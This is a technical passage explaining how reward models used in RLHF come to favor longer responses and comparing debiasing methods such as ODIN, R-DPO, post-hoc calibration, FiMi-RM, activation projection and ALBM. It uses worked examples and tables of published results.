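This is the slope of an ordinary regression of the combined score on length. Moving 0.001 per token from ℓ to q would not change the fit to any preference pair, but it would now make q correlate with length and raise the loss. Over one batch, ODIN's ideal quality score is the combined score minus its best straight-line prediction from length. A developer could compute the same remainder after training an ordinary reward model, but ODIN penalizes the correlation during training, so the features and the combined score can change in response.

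The slope b has to be positive because the loss rewards only a positive correlation in the length head. This suits OpenAssistant, where annotators usually chose the longer response. If annotators mostly preferred shorter responses, the length head could not represent that preference, and the penalty on the quality head would discourage that head from representing it too. The ranking loss and the correlation loss would then conflict.

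Correlations estimated from small batches are noisy. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from 128 responses is typically off by about 0.09, and an estimate from 16 responses by about 0.26. Chen and colleagues trained with a batch size of 128 on eight GPUs, which would leave 16 pairs on each if the batch were split evenly. They therefore collected the scores and lengths from all the GPUs before computing ρ.

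### Orthogonal weights and weight normalization

The correlation loss rarely reaches −1 in practice. If the length head's correlation with length stops at 0.9, the two heads can still have a correlation of up to 0.44 with each other, even when the quality head has none with length. To separate the heads further, Chen and colleagues add an orthogonality loss:

L_O = |W_Q W_Lᵀ|

It is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles. But orthogonal weights do not ensure uncorrelated scores, because the features themselves may be correlated. If S is the covariance matrix of the features, the covariance of the two heads is

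cov(q, ℓ) = W_Q S W_Lᵀ

For example, suppose the network has only two features, the amount of relevant detail and the number of tokens. Both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because detail takes words. Let W_Q = (1, 0), so the quality head outputs the amount of detail, and W_L = (0, 1), so the length head outputs the token count. The weights are orthogonal, so L_O is zero, but the two outputs still have a covariance of 0.8. Since both have a variance of 1, the quality score's correlation with length is also 0.8.

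With these features, removing the correlation requires weights that are not orthogonal. Setting W_Q proportional to (1, −0.8) gives a covariance proportional to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The quality head then scores detail minus 0.8 times length, which is how much detail a response has compared with what its length would predict. A long response and a short one score the same if each has a typical amount of detail for its length. If both weight vectors have unit norm, L_O rises from 0 to 0.62.

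Chen and colleagues expect the network to avoid this conflict by learning different features. If S were the identity matrix, orthogonal weights would give uncorrelated heads, and both losses could reach their minimum together. The transformer can learn such features because training updates all of its parameters. The orthogonality loss doesn't force this change, so the correlation loss has to push the transformer toward those features.

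Both losses also have a trivial solution, Chen and colleagues point out: W_Q = 0. The quality score would then be the same for every response, with no correlation with length, and the product W_Q W_Lᵀ would be zero. The length head could do all the ranking during training, and the policy would later receive a constant reward. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalization, which writes each weight vector as

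W = g · v / ‖v‖

where v sets the direction and the number g sets the length. If g stays fixed, W cannot shrink to zero. In the original version of the technique, training adjusts g as well, so W could still collapse if g did.

Normalization also prevents training from reducing the orthogonality loss, |W_Q W_Lᵀ|, by shrinking either vector instead of turning it. When both vectors have length 1, their product is the cosine of the angle between them, so only turning them can reduce the loss. This does not help the correlation loss, because rescaling a score does not change its Pearson correlation.

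The full loss for a batch of pairs is

L = L_R + λ_L · L_L(chosen) + λ_L · L_L(rejected) + λ_O · L_O

with λ_L = λ_O = 1, values that Chen and colleagues say worked reasonably well without much tuning. At these weights, the correlation terms are large next to the ranking loss. A model that gives every pair even odds has a ranking loss of 0.69, so even perfect ranking could lower the total by no more than that. Taking both correlation terms from 0 to −1 lowers it by 2. In the two-feature example, the correlation and orthogonality terms add up to −0.4 with orthogonal weights and −1.38 with uncorrelated heads, so the correlation loss would win.

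### What zero correlation leaves in the quality score

A batch of four responses shows how the correlation loss can reach its minimum while the quality score still depends on length:

| Tokens | Length head | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 | 2 | 0 |
| 400 | 3 | 1 |

The length head's score rises by 1 for every 100 tokens, so its correlation with length is exactly 1. For the quality head, the lengths differ from their mean of 250 by −150, −50, 50 and 150, and the scores differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The products of these differences are −75, 25, −25 and 75, which add up to zero, so the quality head's correlation with length is zero. The loss is 0 − 1 = −1.

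Yet the length of each of these responses determines its quality score, which is 1 at 100 or 400 tokens and 0 in between. If other responses followed the same pattern, a policy that usually wrote 300 tokens could raise its reward by writing 400, whatever the extra 100 tokens contained.

The zero correlation also depends on which responses are in the batch. Without the 100-token response, the correlation between quality and length among the other three is +0.87. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues point out that a reward's linear reliance on a feature depends on the set of responses as well as on the reward. Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to fixed length penalties, since the covariance of reward and length keeps changing as the policy's responses change. The objection also applies to ODIN, because training removes the quality head's correlation with length on OpenAssistant's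 human-written responses, but the head then scores responses written by a language model.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe ODIN's separation as a necessary condition for preferences that do not depend on length. If the quality score and length were independent, their correlation would be zero, but the batch shows that zero correlation does not imply independence. The loss can also remove real information about quality from the quality score. A score that counted correct, relevant facts would tend to be higher for longer answers, and ODIN's loss would push the part that rises with length into the length head.

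The choice of responses to compare causes a further problem. As Chen and colleagues write the loss, one correlation term covers the chosen responses in a batch and the other covers the rejected ones. A pair contributes one response to each, so the terms mostly compare responses to different prompts. They penalize something close to the pooled correlation, while best-of-N and GRPO depend on comparisons within a prompt. Suppose the quality head gives these scores:

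| Prompt | Tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −1 |
| A | 200 | 2 |
| B | 400 | −2 |
| B | 500 | 1 |

The pooled correlation with length is exactly zero, but for each prompt, the longer response scores 3 points higher. If annotators choose the longer response for one of two prompts like A and one of two prompts like B, the chosen responses have the four lengths and scores in the table, and so do the rejected ones. Neither correlation term penalizes the quality head, although best-of-N would return the longer response to every prompt. This is possible because B's responses have lower scores, and the ranking loss does not constrain that offset between prompts.

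*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. In the four-response batch, the mutual information between length and the quality score is one bit, the most possible for a score with two equally common values. The method trains a second network to predict a biased attribute, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal features for a pair. It then trains the reward model to make that prediction harder. Because the attribute describes two responses to the same prompt, differences between prompts can't hide a bias as they do in the example with A and B. If the second network predicts poorly, though, the penalty can miss information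 about length that the features still contain.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) argues more broadly that existing debiasing methods typically lack rigorous guarantees. This criticism is fair for ODIN, because its loss only specifies a correlation with length over a batch. Experiments have to test whether the quality score also stops depending on length in other ways.

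### How well ODIN's reward model separates the two

To test the method, Chen and colleagues trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant. They removed conversations that were not in English and split each ranking into every possible pair, so four ranked responses to a prompt gave six comparisons. They trained all the parameters for three epochs. For both the ordinary reward model and ODIN, they tried three learning rates and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy.

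The table shows Chen and colleagues' results on held-out pairs. The ODIN rows are for the quality head, first with the correlation loss alone and then with the orthogonality loss added. The last two columns give accuracy on pairs where annotators chose the longer response and on pairs where they chose the shorter one.

| Reward model | Pearson | Kendall | Spearman | Accuracy | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen |
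|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 0.422 | 0.338 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, λ_O = 0 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN, λ_O = 1 | −0.03 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Kendall's τ is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation on the same data, so the two figures for the ordinary model may have been swapped. Either way, all three correlations fall almost to zero. The loss targets only the Pearson correlation, so the fall in the rank correlations is additional evidence against a steady rise or fall that a straight line would miss. However, a U-shaped dependence like the one in the four-response batch would also give rank correlations of zero.

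The accuracy figures also look encouraging at first. Always choosing the longer response would be correct on 66% of these pairs, yet the quality head's accuracy fell by less than a point when it lost its correlation with length. Chen and colleagues conclude that the head makes better use of the content. Most of the improvement comes from the correlation loss. Adding the orthogonality loss brings the correlations slightly closer to zero and lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, but these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

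The results are less favorable when split by the length of the chosen response. With both losses, accuracy falls by 4.4 points when annotators chose the longer response and rises by 6.1 points when they chose the shorter one. This narrows the gap only from 47.5 points to 37, and the quality head is still correct less than half the time when annotators chose the shorter response.

The quality head favored the longer response in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the annotators. The 73% is a weighted average of its rates in two groups, 82.4% in the pairs where annotators chose the longer response (66% of all pairs) and 54.6% in the pairs where they chose the shorter one (34%).

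The quality head favors the longer of two responses to the same prompt 73% of the time, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.46, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary model. Over the pooled responses, τ is 0.008, so the pooled correlation almost disappeared while most of the preference for longer responses within a prompt remained. As the example with prompts A and B shows, the quality head can offset that preference in the pooled data by giving lower scores to responses on prompts whose responses are long.

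If a policy produced pairs of responses like those in OpenAssistant, best-of-2 with ODIN's quality head would return the longer one about 73% of the time. The near-zero correlations therefore do not show that the length effect is gone from the comparisons that matter for training a policy. However, the 73% does not by itself prove that the quality head overstates the annotators' preference for length, and the same is true of the ordinary model's 78%.

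## Estimating the length effect and subtracting it

ODIN takes length out of the score while the reward model trains. Many developers instead start with a reward model that someone else has trained. They can estimate how much of each score comes from length and subtract that amount. The simplest estimate is a constant times the number of tokens. More flexible methods fit a curve to the scores or look for length in the reward model's internal activations.

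### A fixed penalty per token

The fixed penalty changes the reward to

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · |y|

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens or characters and the developer chooses α. It costs almost nothing to compute. It assumes that the reward model overpays for each extra token by the same amount, whatever the prompt and however long the response already is.

In the earlier example of two equally good responses, one was 200 tokens longer and scored 0.2 higher. If α is 0.001 per token, the penalty cancels the difference, and the policy writes each response half the time. If α is 0.002, the shorter response scores 0.2 higher instead. At a β of 0.1, the policy would write the shorter response 88% of the time, so the bias would be just as strong in the other direction.

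The right α also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied a penalty of 0.001 per character to 33 reward models, so an extra 600 characters lowers a response's score by 0.6 points. This is about a fifth of the average gap between chosen and rejected responses for the Allen Institute's reward model (2.8 points), but only 6% of the gap for Skywork's (10.7 points). Averaged over the 33 models, the penalty reduced the absolute pooled Spearman correlation with length only from 0.293 to 0.209. It reversed no choices for some models with a strong preference for length, and it made other models favor short responses.

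### R-DPO: the same penalty inside the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the objective from which DPO's loss follows:

E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The optimal policy has the same form as before, with r − α|y| in place of r. Solving for the reward gives

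r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

The last term cancels in every comparison, as in ordinary DPO. The resulting loss is called R-DPO:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

This reward also has the form q + ℓ. The quality part q is the policy's implicit reward, and the length part ℓ is α|y|, where the developer sets α in advance. The length part already accounts for some of the annotators' choices, so the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer response was chosen. When training starts, the policy equals the SFT model and both logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair's gradient a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01, the weight is 0.38 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for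 each example.

They tested the loss on Pythia 2.8B with two datasets, Anthropic's HH dialogues and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. In HH, preferred answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, while R-DPO's answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

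The benefit is clearer when comparing policies of equal length. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short if β is large, because the policy then stays near the SFT model. R-DPO runs with a smaller β produced answers of the same average length as ordinary DPO runs with β at 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. The penalty therefore let the policy move further from the SFT model in ways other than length. Over two epochs on HH, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate in the first tenth of an epoch, while its answers nearly doubled in length. R-DPO improved throughout and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

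Park and colleagues also measured how strongly the implicit reward depended on length. On answers in the training data, they found little or no correlation, and a negative one with a strong penalty. This did not carry over to answers that the trained policies wrote themselves, where length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward, even for policies trained with the penalty. Some of this would occur without any length bias. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on text that the policy samples, each token's expected contribution is zero or positive, so longer answers tend to accumulate more reward.

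### Post-hoc calibration: fitting a curve to the scores

Huang and colleagues use a reward model's own scores to estimate how much to subtract at each length. They write the score as r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|), where r* is the calibrated reward and b is a bias that depends only on length. In the simplest version of their method, they estimate b for a response as the average score of all responses of similar length.

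Suppose a reward model scores a short and a long response to each of three prompts. The short responses have an average score of 1.0 and the long ones 2.5. Two responses count as "similar" in length if they are within 50 tokens of each other.

| Prompt | Tokens | Score | Average at similar length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A | 290 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
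| B | 100 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 300 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 110 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| C | 310 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The longer response originally scores higher for every prompt, by 1.0, 3.0 and 0.5 points. Calibration subtracts 1.5 from each margin, leaving −0.5, +1.5 and −1.0. The longer response now scores higher only for prompt B, where its lead was larger than usual for a response of its length.

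A narrow window averages too few responses and a wide one blurs the curve, so Huang and colleagues prefer locally weighted regression. For each response, the algorithm selects a fixed fraction of the dataset, often a third, made up of the responses closest to it in length. It fits a straight line of score against length to these, giving the closest ones the most weight. The line's value at the original response's length is the estimate of b. The algorithm then refits several times, giving less weight to responses whose scores are far from the curve. The estimates can follow a curved relationship because each response has its own line.

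The method needs no labels or retraining, and calibrating 300,000 scored responses takes 30 seconds on one CPU. It assumes that the data contain enough responses near each length and that the bias changes gradually with length. It also assumes that true quality does not depend on length, so any trend in the average score as length changes must be bias.

On RewardBench, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.93 points across the 33 reward models, or 3.11 points when Huang and colleagues applied the fixed penalty first. No model lost more than about one point. But this kind of correction has an advantage on RewardBench, because the shorter response is correct 60% of the time overall and 90% of the time on the "Chat Hard" subset. When Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the calibration, they got the best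 results by subtracting 1.4 times the fitted curve, which goes past neutral and penalizes length.

The training results are stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained with DPO on those pairs. Other researchers had already sampled the responses from the starting model. The table gives the average response length in characters and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which adjust a GPT-4 judge's preferences for differences in length.

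| Policy and reward model | Win rate: original, calibrated | Characters: original, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8%, 51.4% | 2,404, 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0%, 50.5% | 2,438, 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8%, 69.5% | 2,365, 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2%, 70.5% | 2,106, 1,780 |

The fixed penalty achieved much of the same gain, with 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX. However, one value of α does not suit every model. Huang and colleagues also used reward models as judges and measured how much a language model's win rate varied when they asked it to be concise or detailed. With Eurus-RM-7b as the judge, the variation was 37.8% under the fixed penalty and 11.8% under calibration.

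Calibration can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues applied the simple averaging version to the implicit rewards of DPO models, the accuracy of one model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, fell from 71.5% to 49.9%.

### FiMi-RM: training the reward model against the curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also estimate a curve, but they use it to retrain the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

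1. **Warm-up.** An ordinary reward model trains on preference pairs and picks up a length bias.
2. **Fitting.** A small second network receives only the number of tokens in a response and outputs a predicted reward r̂. Its loss is −|ρ(r, r̂)|, so it learns whatever function of length correlates most strongly with the reward.
3. **Debiasing.** The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, which pushes its scores away from the fitted curve. The two networks take turns every eight steps, so the small network can find any dependence on length that remains.

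This penalty can detect patterns that ODIN's cannot. In the batch of four responses whose quality scores were 1, 0, 0 and 1 in order of length, the scores had no correlation with length, but the small network could learn to output those same scores from the lengths, and the correlation between r and r̂ would then be 1. If the small network fits perfectly, the penalty reaches zero only when the average reward is the same at every length. But the correlation is still computed across a batch of responses to different prompts, so differences between prompts can hide a length bias among responses to the same prompt, as with ODIN.

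The fitted curve for a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed per-token penalty large enough for the first 100 tokens would therefore penalize longer responses too much.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 HH samples. They used the models for best-of-8 sampling and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table gives the Qwen results. It lists accuracy first on test pairs where annotators chose the longer response, then on pairs where they chose the shorter one. Win rates are length-controlled and measured against the SFT model.

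| Reward model | Accuracy: longer chosen, shorter chosen | Best-of-8: win rate, tokens | DPO: win rate, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7%, 56.9% | 68.3%, 148 | 58.6%, 254 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8%, 59.0% | 69.2%, 144 | 57.7%, 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6%, 59.5% | 71.4%, 115 | 58.9%, 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6%, 65.7% | 72.6%, 125 | 62.2%, 174 |

Annotators chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. Based on the split accuracies, the ordinary reward model favored the longer response in about 65% of pairs, ODIN in 63% and FiMi-RM in 57%. FiMi-RM therefore reduced the preference for length within prompts, even though its loss does not directly target that preference. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary model's, at 69.8% compared with 70.1%.

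With Gemma, FiMi-RM again had the highest length-controlled win rates, 66.7% for best-of-8 and 59.5% for DPO, compared with 63.5% and 58.0% for ODIN. Some of these leads are only one or two points. Zhao and colleagues did not compare FiMi-RM with post-hoc calibration, which can also model a nonlinear length effect and takes far less compute.

### Projecting length out of the activations

A reward model computes its score from a vector of activations h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in that vector that represents length, then remove it. They start with concise and padded correct answers to school mathematics problems, like those in their padding test. The length direction p is the average activation for the padded answers minus the average for the concise ones, rescaled to have length 1. At scoring time, they replace h with

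h′ = h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest.

If the last layer is linear, with weights w, this is also a subtraction from the score:

r̃ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The first factor is how wordy the response appears in the activations, and the second, w · p, is how strongly the reward model rewards wordiness. The projection lowers the scores of wordy responses if the model rewards wordiness (w · p is positive) and raises them if the model penalizes it (w · p is negative). A fixed penalty for wordiness would worsen a model that already penalizes it.

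The method requires the reward model's weights and a set of paired answers, but no retraining. It assumes that a single direction captures most of the length effect and that the wordy and concise versions of an answer deserve the same score. Both versions answer the same question, so differences between prompts cancel when Fein and colleagues compute p.

On the padding test, the projection narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and padded correct answers, both for the older DeBERTa model, which favored padding, and for recent models that penalized it. Although the projection used a direction derived from mathematics problems, it also had an effect on RewardBench 2, which covers many other tasks. DeBERTa's pooled Spearman correlation with length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Skywork-Llama-8B's rose from 0.267 to 0.305, as it should for a model that penalizes padded answers, so a rise in the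 pooled correlation alone doesn't mean that the projection failed.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior because the loss is reliably smaller than five points. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The projection also tended to narrow the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. A narrower gap acts like a larger β, so a policy trained on the new scores may change less for reasons unrelated to length.

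### A retest with best-of-64

In 2026 Lamparth and colleagues compared calibration and projection on the five reward models from the bias tests. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were partly testing their own method against a competing one. The team fitted each correction on a separate set of prompts, then used the corrected reward models to pick the best of the 64 responses to each of the 512 AlpacaEval prompts from the earlier measurements. For this test they took the projection direction from AlpacaEval responses instead of mathematics answers.

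Calibration succeeded by the pooled measure, reducing the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates against the responses the uncorrected reward model picked. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: uncorrected, calibrated, projected | Win rate: calibrated, projected |
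|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168, +0.048, +0.005 | 50.4%, 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.099, −0.011 | 48.7%, 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134, −0.065, +0.087 | 50.1%, 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065, −0.138, +0.032 | 48.2%, 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088, −0.228, +0.041 | 51.2%, 51.8% |

After calibration, all four recent models favored shorter responses to the same prompt, and for three of them the correlation between length and score grew in absolute value. To see how this can happen, suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to both responses to prompt D, which have 100 and 200 tokens, and a score of 3 to both responses to prompt E, which have 300 and 400. The model doesn't favor either length within a prompt. But a straight line fitted to the four points rises by 0.8 for every 100 tokens. Subtracting that line brings the correlation across all four responses to zero,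 and the shorter response to each prompt now scores 0.8 higher than the longer one.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend estimating the length effect in a way that ignores differences in reward between prompts. In the example, subtracting each prompt's average score first would leave no slope to remove. The retest used Huang and colleagues' calibration as published, without this change.

On GSM8K, calibration produced errors in the opposite direction. The accuracy column gives the share of the 807 held-out problems where the picked response was correct.

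| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: uncorrected, calibrated, projected | Accuracy: uncorrected, calibrated, projected |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297, +0.015, −0.005 | 32.8%, 32.3%, 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030, +0.146, +0.001 | 71.5%, 67.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022, +0.112, −0.007 | 68.3%, 68.3%, 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005, +0.134, −0.008 | 71.9%, 71.3%, 71.9% |
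| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024, +0.074, −0.013 | 65.8%, 66.2%, 65.7% |

All four recent models had almost no length preference on GSM8K before calibration but favored longer responses afterward. This is probably because harder problems need longer solutions, which are wrong more often and so receive lower scores. The pooled curve would then slope downward, and subtracting it would raise the scores of longer responses relative to shorter ones.

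These correlations are a problem for calibration, but the effects on the responses picked are small. Calibrated win rates on AlpacaEval range from 48.2% to 51.2%, and the only large change in accuracy is a 3.6-point drop for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Lamparth and colleagues tested only a calibration strength of 1, so a weaker correction might have done better. They also note that the length-controlled win rate can itself shift when response lengths change.

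A near-zero correlation with length does not guarantee better choices. The projection almost removed AllenAI-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval, yet that model had the lowest win rate in the table, 46.2%. The removed direction may have carried information about quality as well as length. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B gained slightly from calibration, even though it ended with the strongest preference for short responses. On GSM8K, the projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

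### When quality does vary with length

In the calibration example with prompts A, B and C, the longer responses lost 1.5 points relative to the shorter ones, and they would have lost the same amount whether those points rewarded padding or useful detail. Huang and colleagues rule out the second case with their independence assumption, which requires the true difference in quality between any two lengths to average zero. FiMi-RM's penalty also treats any trend in average reward with length as bias. A fixed penalty and R-DPO allow quality to vary with length in principle, but only if the developer sets α to match the bias alone, a value the developer can't determine from the preference data.

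The assumption fails on common datasets. The better response is the shorter one in 60% of RewardBench pairs, and annotators chose the longer one in 58% of Zhao and colleagues' HH test pairs. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that human preferences are independent of length, because people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one and sometimes ask for more detail.

Huang and colleagues give the example of asking for concise answers in every prompt, which makes length relevant to quality throughout the dataset. They propose multiplying the fitted curve by a constant γ before subtracting it. The developer sets γ above or below 1 based on what they know about the prompts. A single γ can't help when some prompts ask for one sentence and others for a full explanation. Quality could then have no overall trend with length, as the assumption requires, but the correction would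 still be wrong for both groups.

Fein and colleagues want to stop wordiness alone from making a reward model prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one, which is a narrower goal than a reward that ignores length. This standard suits school mathematics, where a short solution can be complete and a longer version is no more correct. They acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where the extra words may be part of what the user asked for.

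## Deciding when length should count

Length is sometimes a good reason to prefer a response. Explaining how vaccines work takes more words than giving a date, and a user who asks for fifty words has made length part of the task. ODIN discards its length score before policy training, which makes sense only if length is never a reason to prefer a response.

Users also differ in how much they like long responses. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) found this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using more than 115,000 votes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' responses to their own prompts. In their statistical model, the value of length is made up of an average, a shift that depends on the prompt, and a deviation for each user. Accuracy is a separate term, so the value of length does not simply reflect longer answers being more accurate.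 Fradkin and colleagues give the example of someone who usually likes detailed explanations but asks for a short one today. Past choices can reveal this person's usual preference but not today's request, which appears only in the prompt.

### Information and padding

Hu and colleagues' split of quality into desirability and information helps separate good reasons for preferring a long answer from bad ones. They write the quality of a response y to a prompt x as

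Q(y | x) ∝ D(y | x) + H(y | x)

Hu and colleagues distinguish desirability (D), which does not depend on length, from the amount of information (H). They measure H as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the response adds beyond what the prompt already determined. When GPT-4 was the judge, long answers full of broad, unrelated details lost to ordinary answers, as did repetitive ones.

People valued information too. Human judges preferred GPT-4's concise answers to ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, but preferred its detailed answers 61.6% of the time. The corresponding length-controlled win rates were 35.2% and 54.1%. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic won 66.7% of human comparisons but had a length-controlled win rate of 49.4%, so the adjustment removed a lead that people thought the answers deserved.

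Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten ranked detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest, which Hu and colleagues present as length bias. But the human judges preferred the answers in the same order, so the ranking alone is not evidence of bias.

### What a zero correlation removes

Suppose each useful fact in a response is worth 0.1 points, and responses contain one useful fact per 20 tokens on average. Useful facts then add 0.005 points per token. If the reward model also wrongly adds 0.002 points for every token, whatever it contains, scores rise by 0.007 points per token.

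Suppose a 100-token answer contains five useful facts and a 300-token answer contains fifteen. The longer answer is better by 1.0 point, but the reward model scores it 1.4 points higher, so the right correction would remove 0.4. Forcing the correlation with length to zero removes 0.007 points for each of the 200 extra tokens, which is the full 1.4, and the two answers tie. The quality score then can't favor a longer answer even when the question needs the extra facts.

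This is overcorrection. The scores show only the total of 0.007, so a developer needs other evidence about when length is useful, and the prompt is an obvious source of it.

### ALBM: a weight that depends on the prompt

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep the length score and let the prompt determine how much it counts. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), starts with ODIN's quality and length heads. A third head reads only the prompt and outputs a weight w(x). The reward is

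r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y)

ODIN's policy reward is the special case where w is always zero. The training loss has four parts:

- **Ranking:** the Bradley-Terry loss on the combined reward r.
- **Separate ranking:** one Bradley-Terry loss on q alone and another on ℓ alone.
- **Correlation:** the same as in ODIN.
- **Orthogonality:** also the same as in ODIN.

The total is the ranking loss plus the other three, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

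The weight is learned from the ranking loss, without a label of its own. A larger weight lowers the loss when annotators chose the longer response to a prompt, and a smaller weight lowers it when they chose the shorter one. One pair is weak evidence of whether its prompt calls for a long response, so the third head has to generalize from similar prompts. The formula allows the weight to become negative, which would favor short responses.

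ALBM's separate ranking loss may undermine the separation of length from quality. Unlike ODIN, ALBM also trains the quality head to predict the annotators' choices by itself, which can push it to learn length again. The correlation penalty discourages this, but Li and colleagues note that it captures only linear dependence.

In the example below, the length score is 1 point per 100 tokens. The responses' quality and length scores are the same across prompts, and only the weights differ.

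| Prompt | Tokens | Quality | Length score | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | 100 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 |
| How do vaccines work? | 300 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| What makes garlic spicy? | 100 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| What makes garlic spicy? | 300 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

ALBM ranks the long answer about vaccines and the short answer about garlic first. Ranking by quality score alone would put the short answer first both times, and a fixed length weight of 0.4 would put the long answer first both times. The ranking switches at a weight of 0.1, where the long answer's 2 extra points for length cancel its 0.2-point deficit in quality.

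### Does ALBM know which prompts need length?

Bu and colleagues trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT. They call a pair "length-sensitive" if annotators chose the longer response and "length-neutral" if annotators chose the shorter one. Each group's failure rate is the share of its pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-neutral | Failures, length-sensitive |
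|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

ODIN's accuracy fell by more than four points, a much larger drop than Chen and colleagues found on OpenAssistant. It made fewer mistakes when annotators chose the shorter answer but more than twice as many when they chose the longer one. ALBM kept most of the improvement where annotators chose the shorter answer and reversed much of the increase in mistakes where they chose the longer one.

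The names "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" are misleading, though, because pairs are grouped by which answer won rather than by what the question called for. A short answer can win on a question that needs detail because the long answer is wrong, and two pairs for the same question can fall into different groups. Each failure rate is the model's error rate on one group. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would have a failure rate of 0% on length-sensitive pairs and 100% on length-neutral ones, even if it ignored the prompt.

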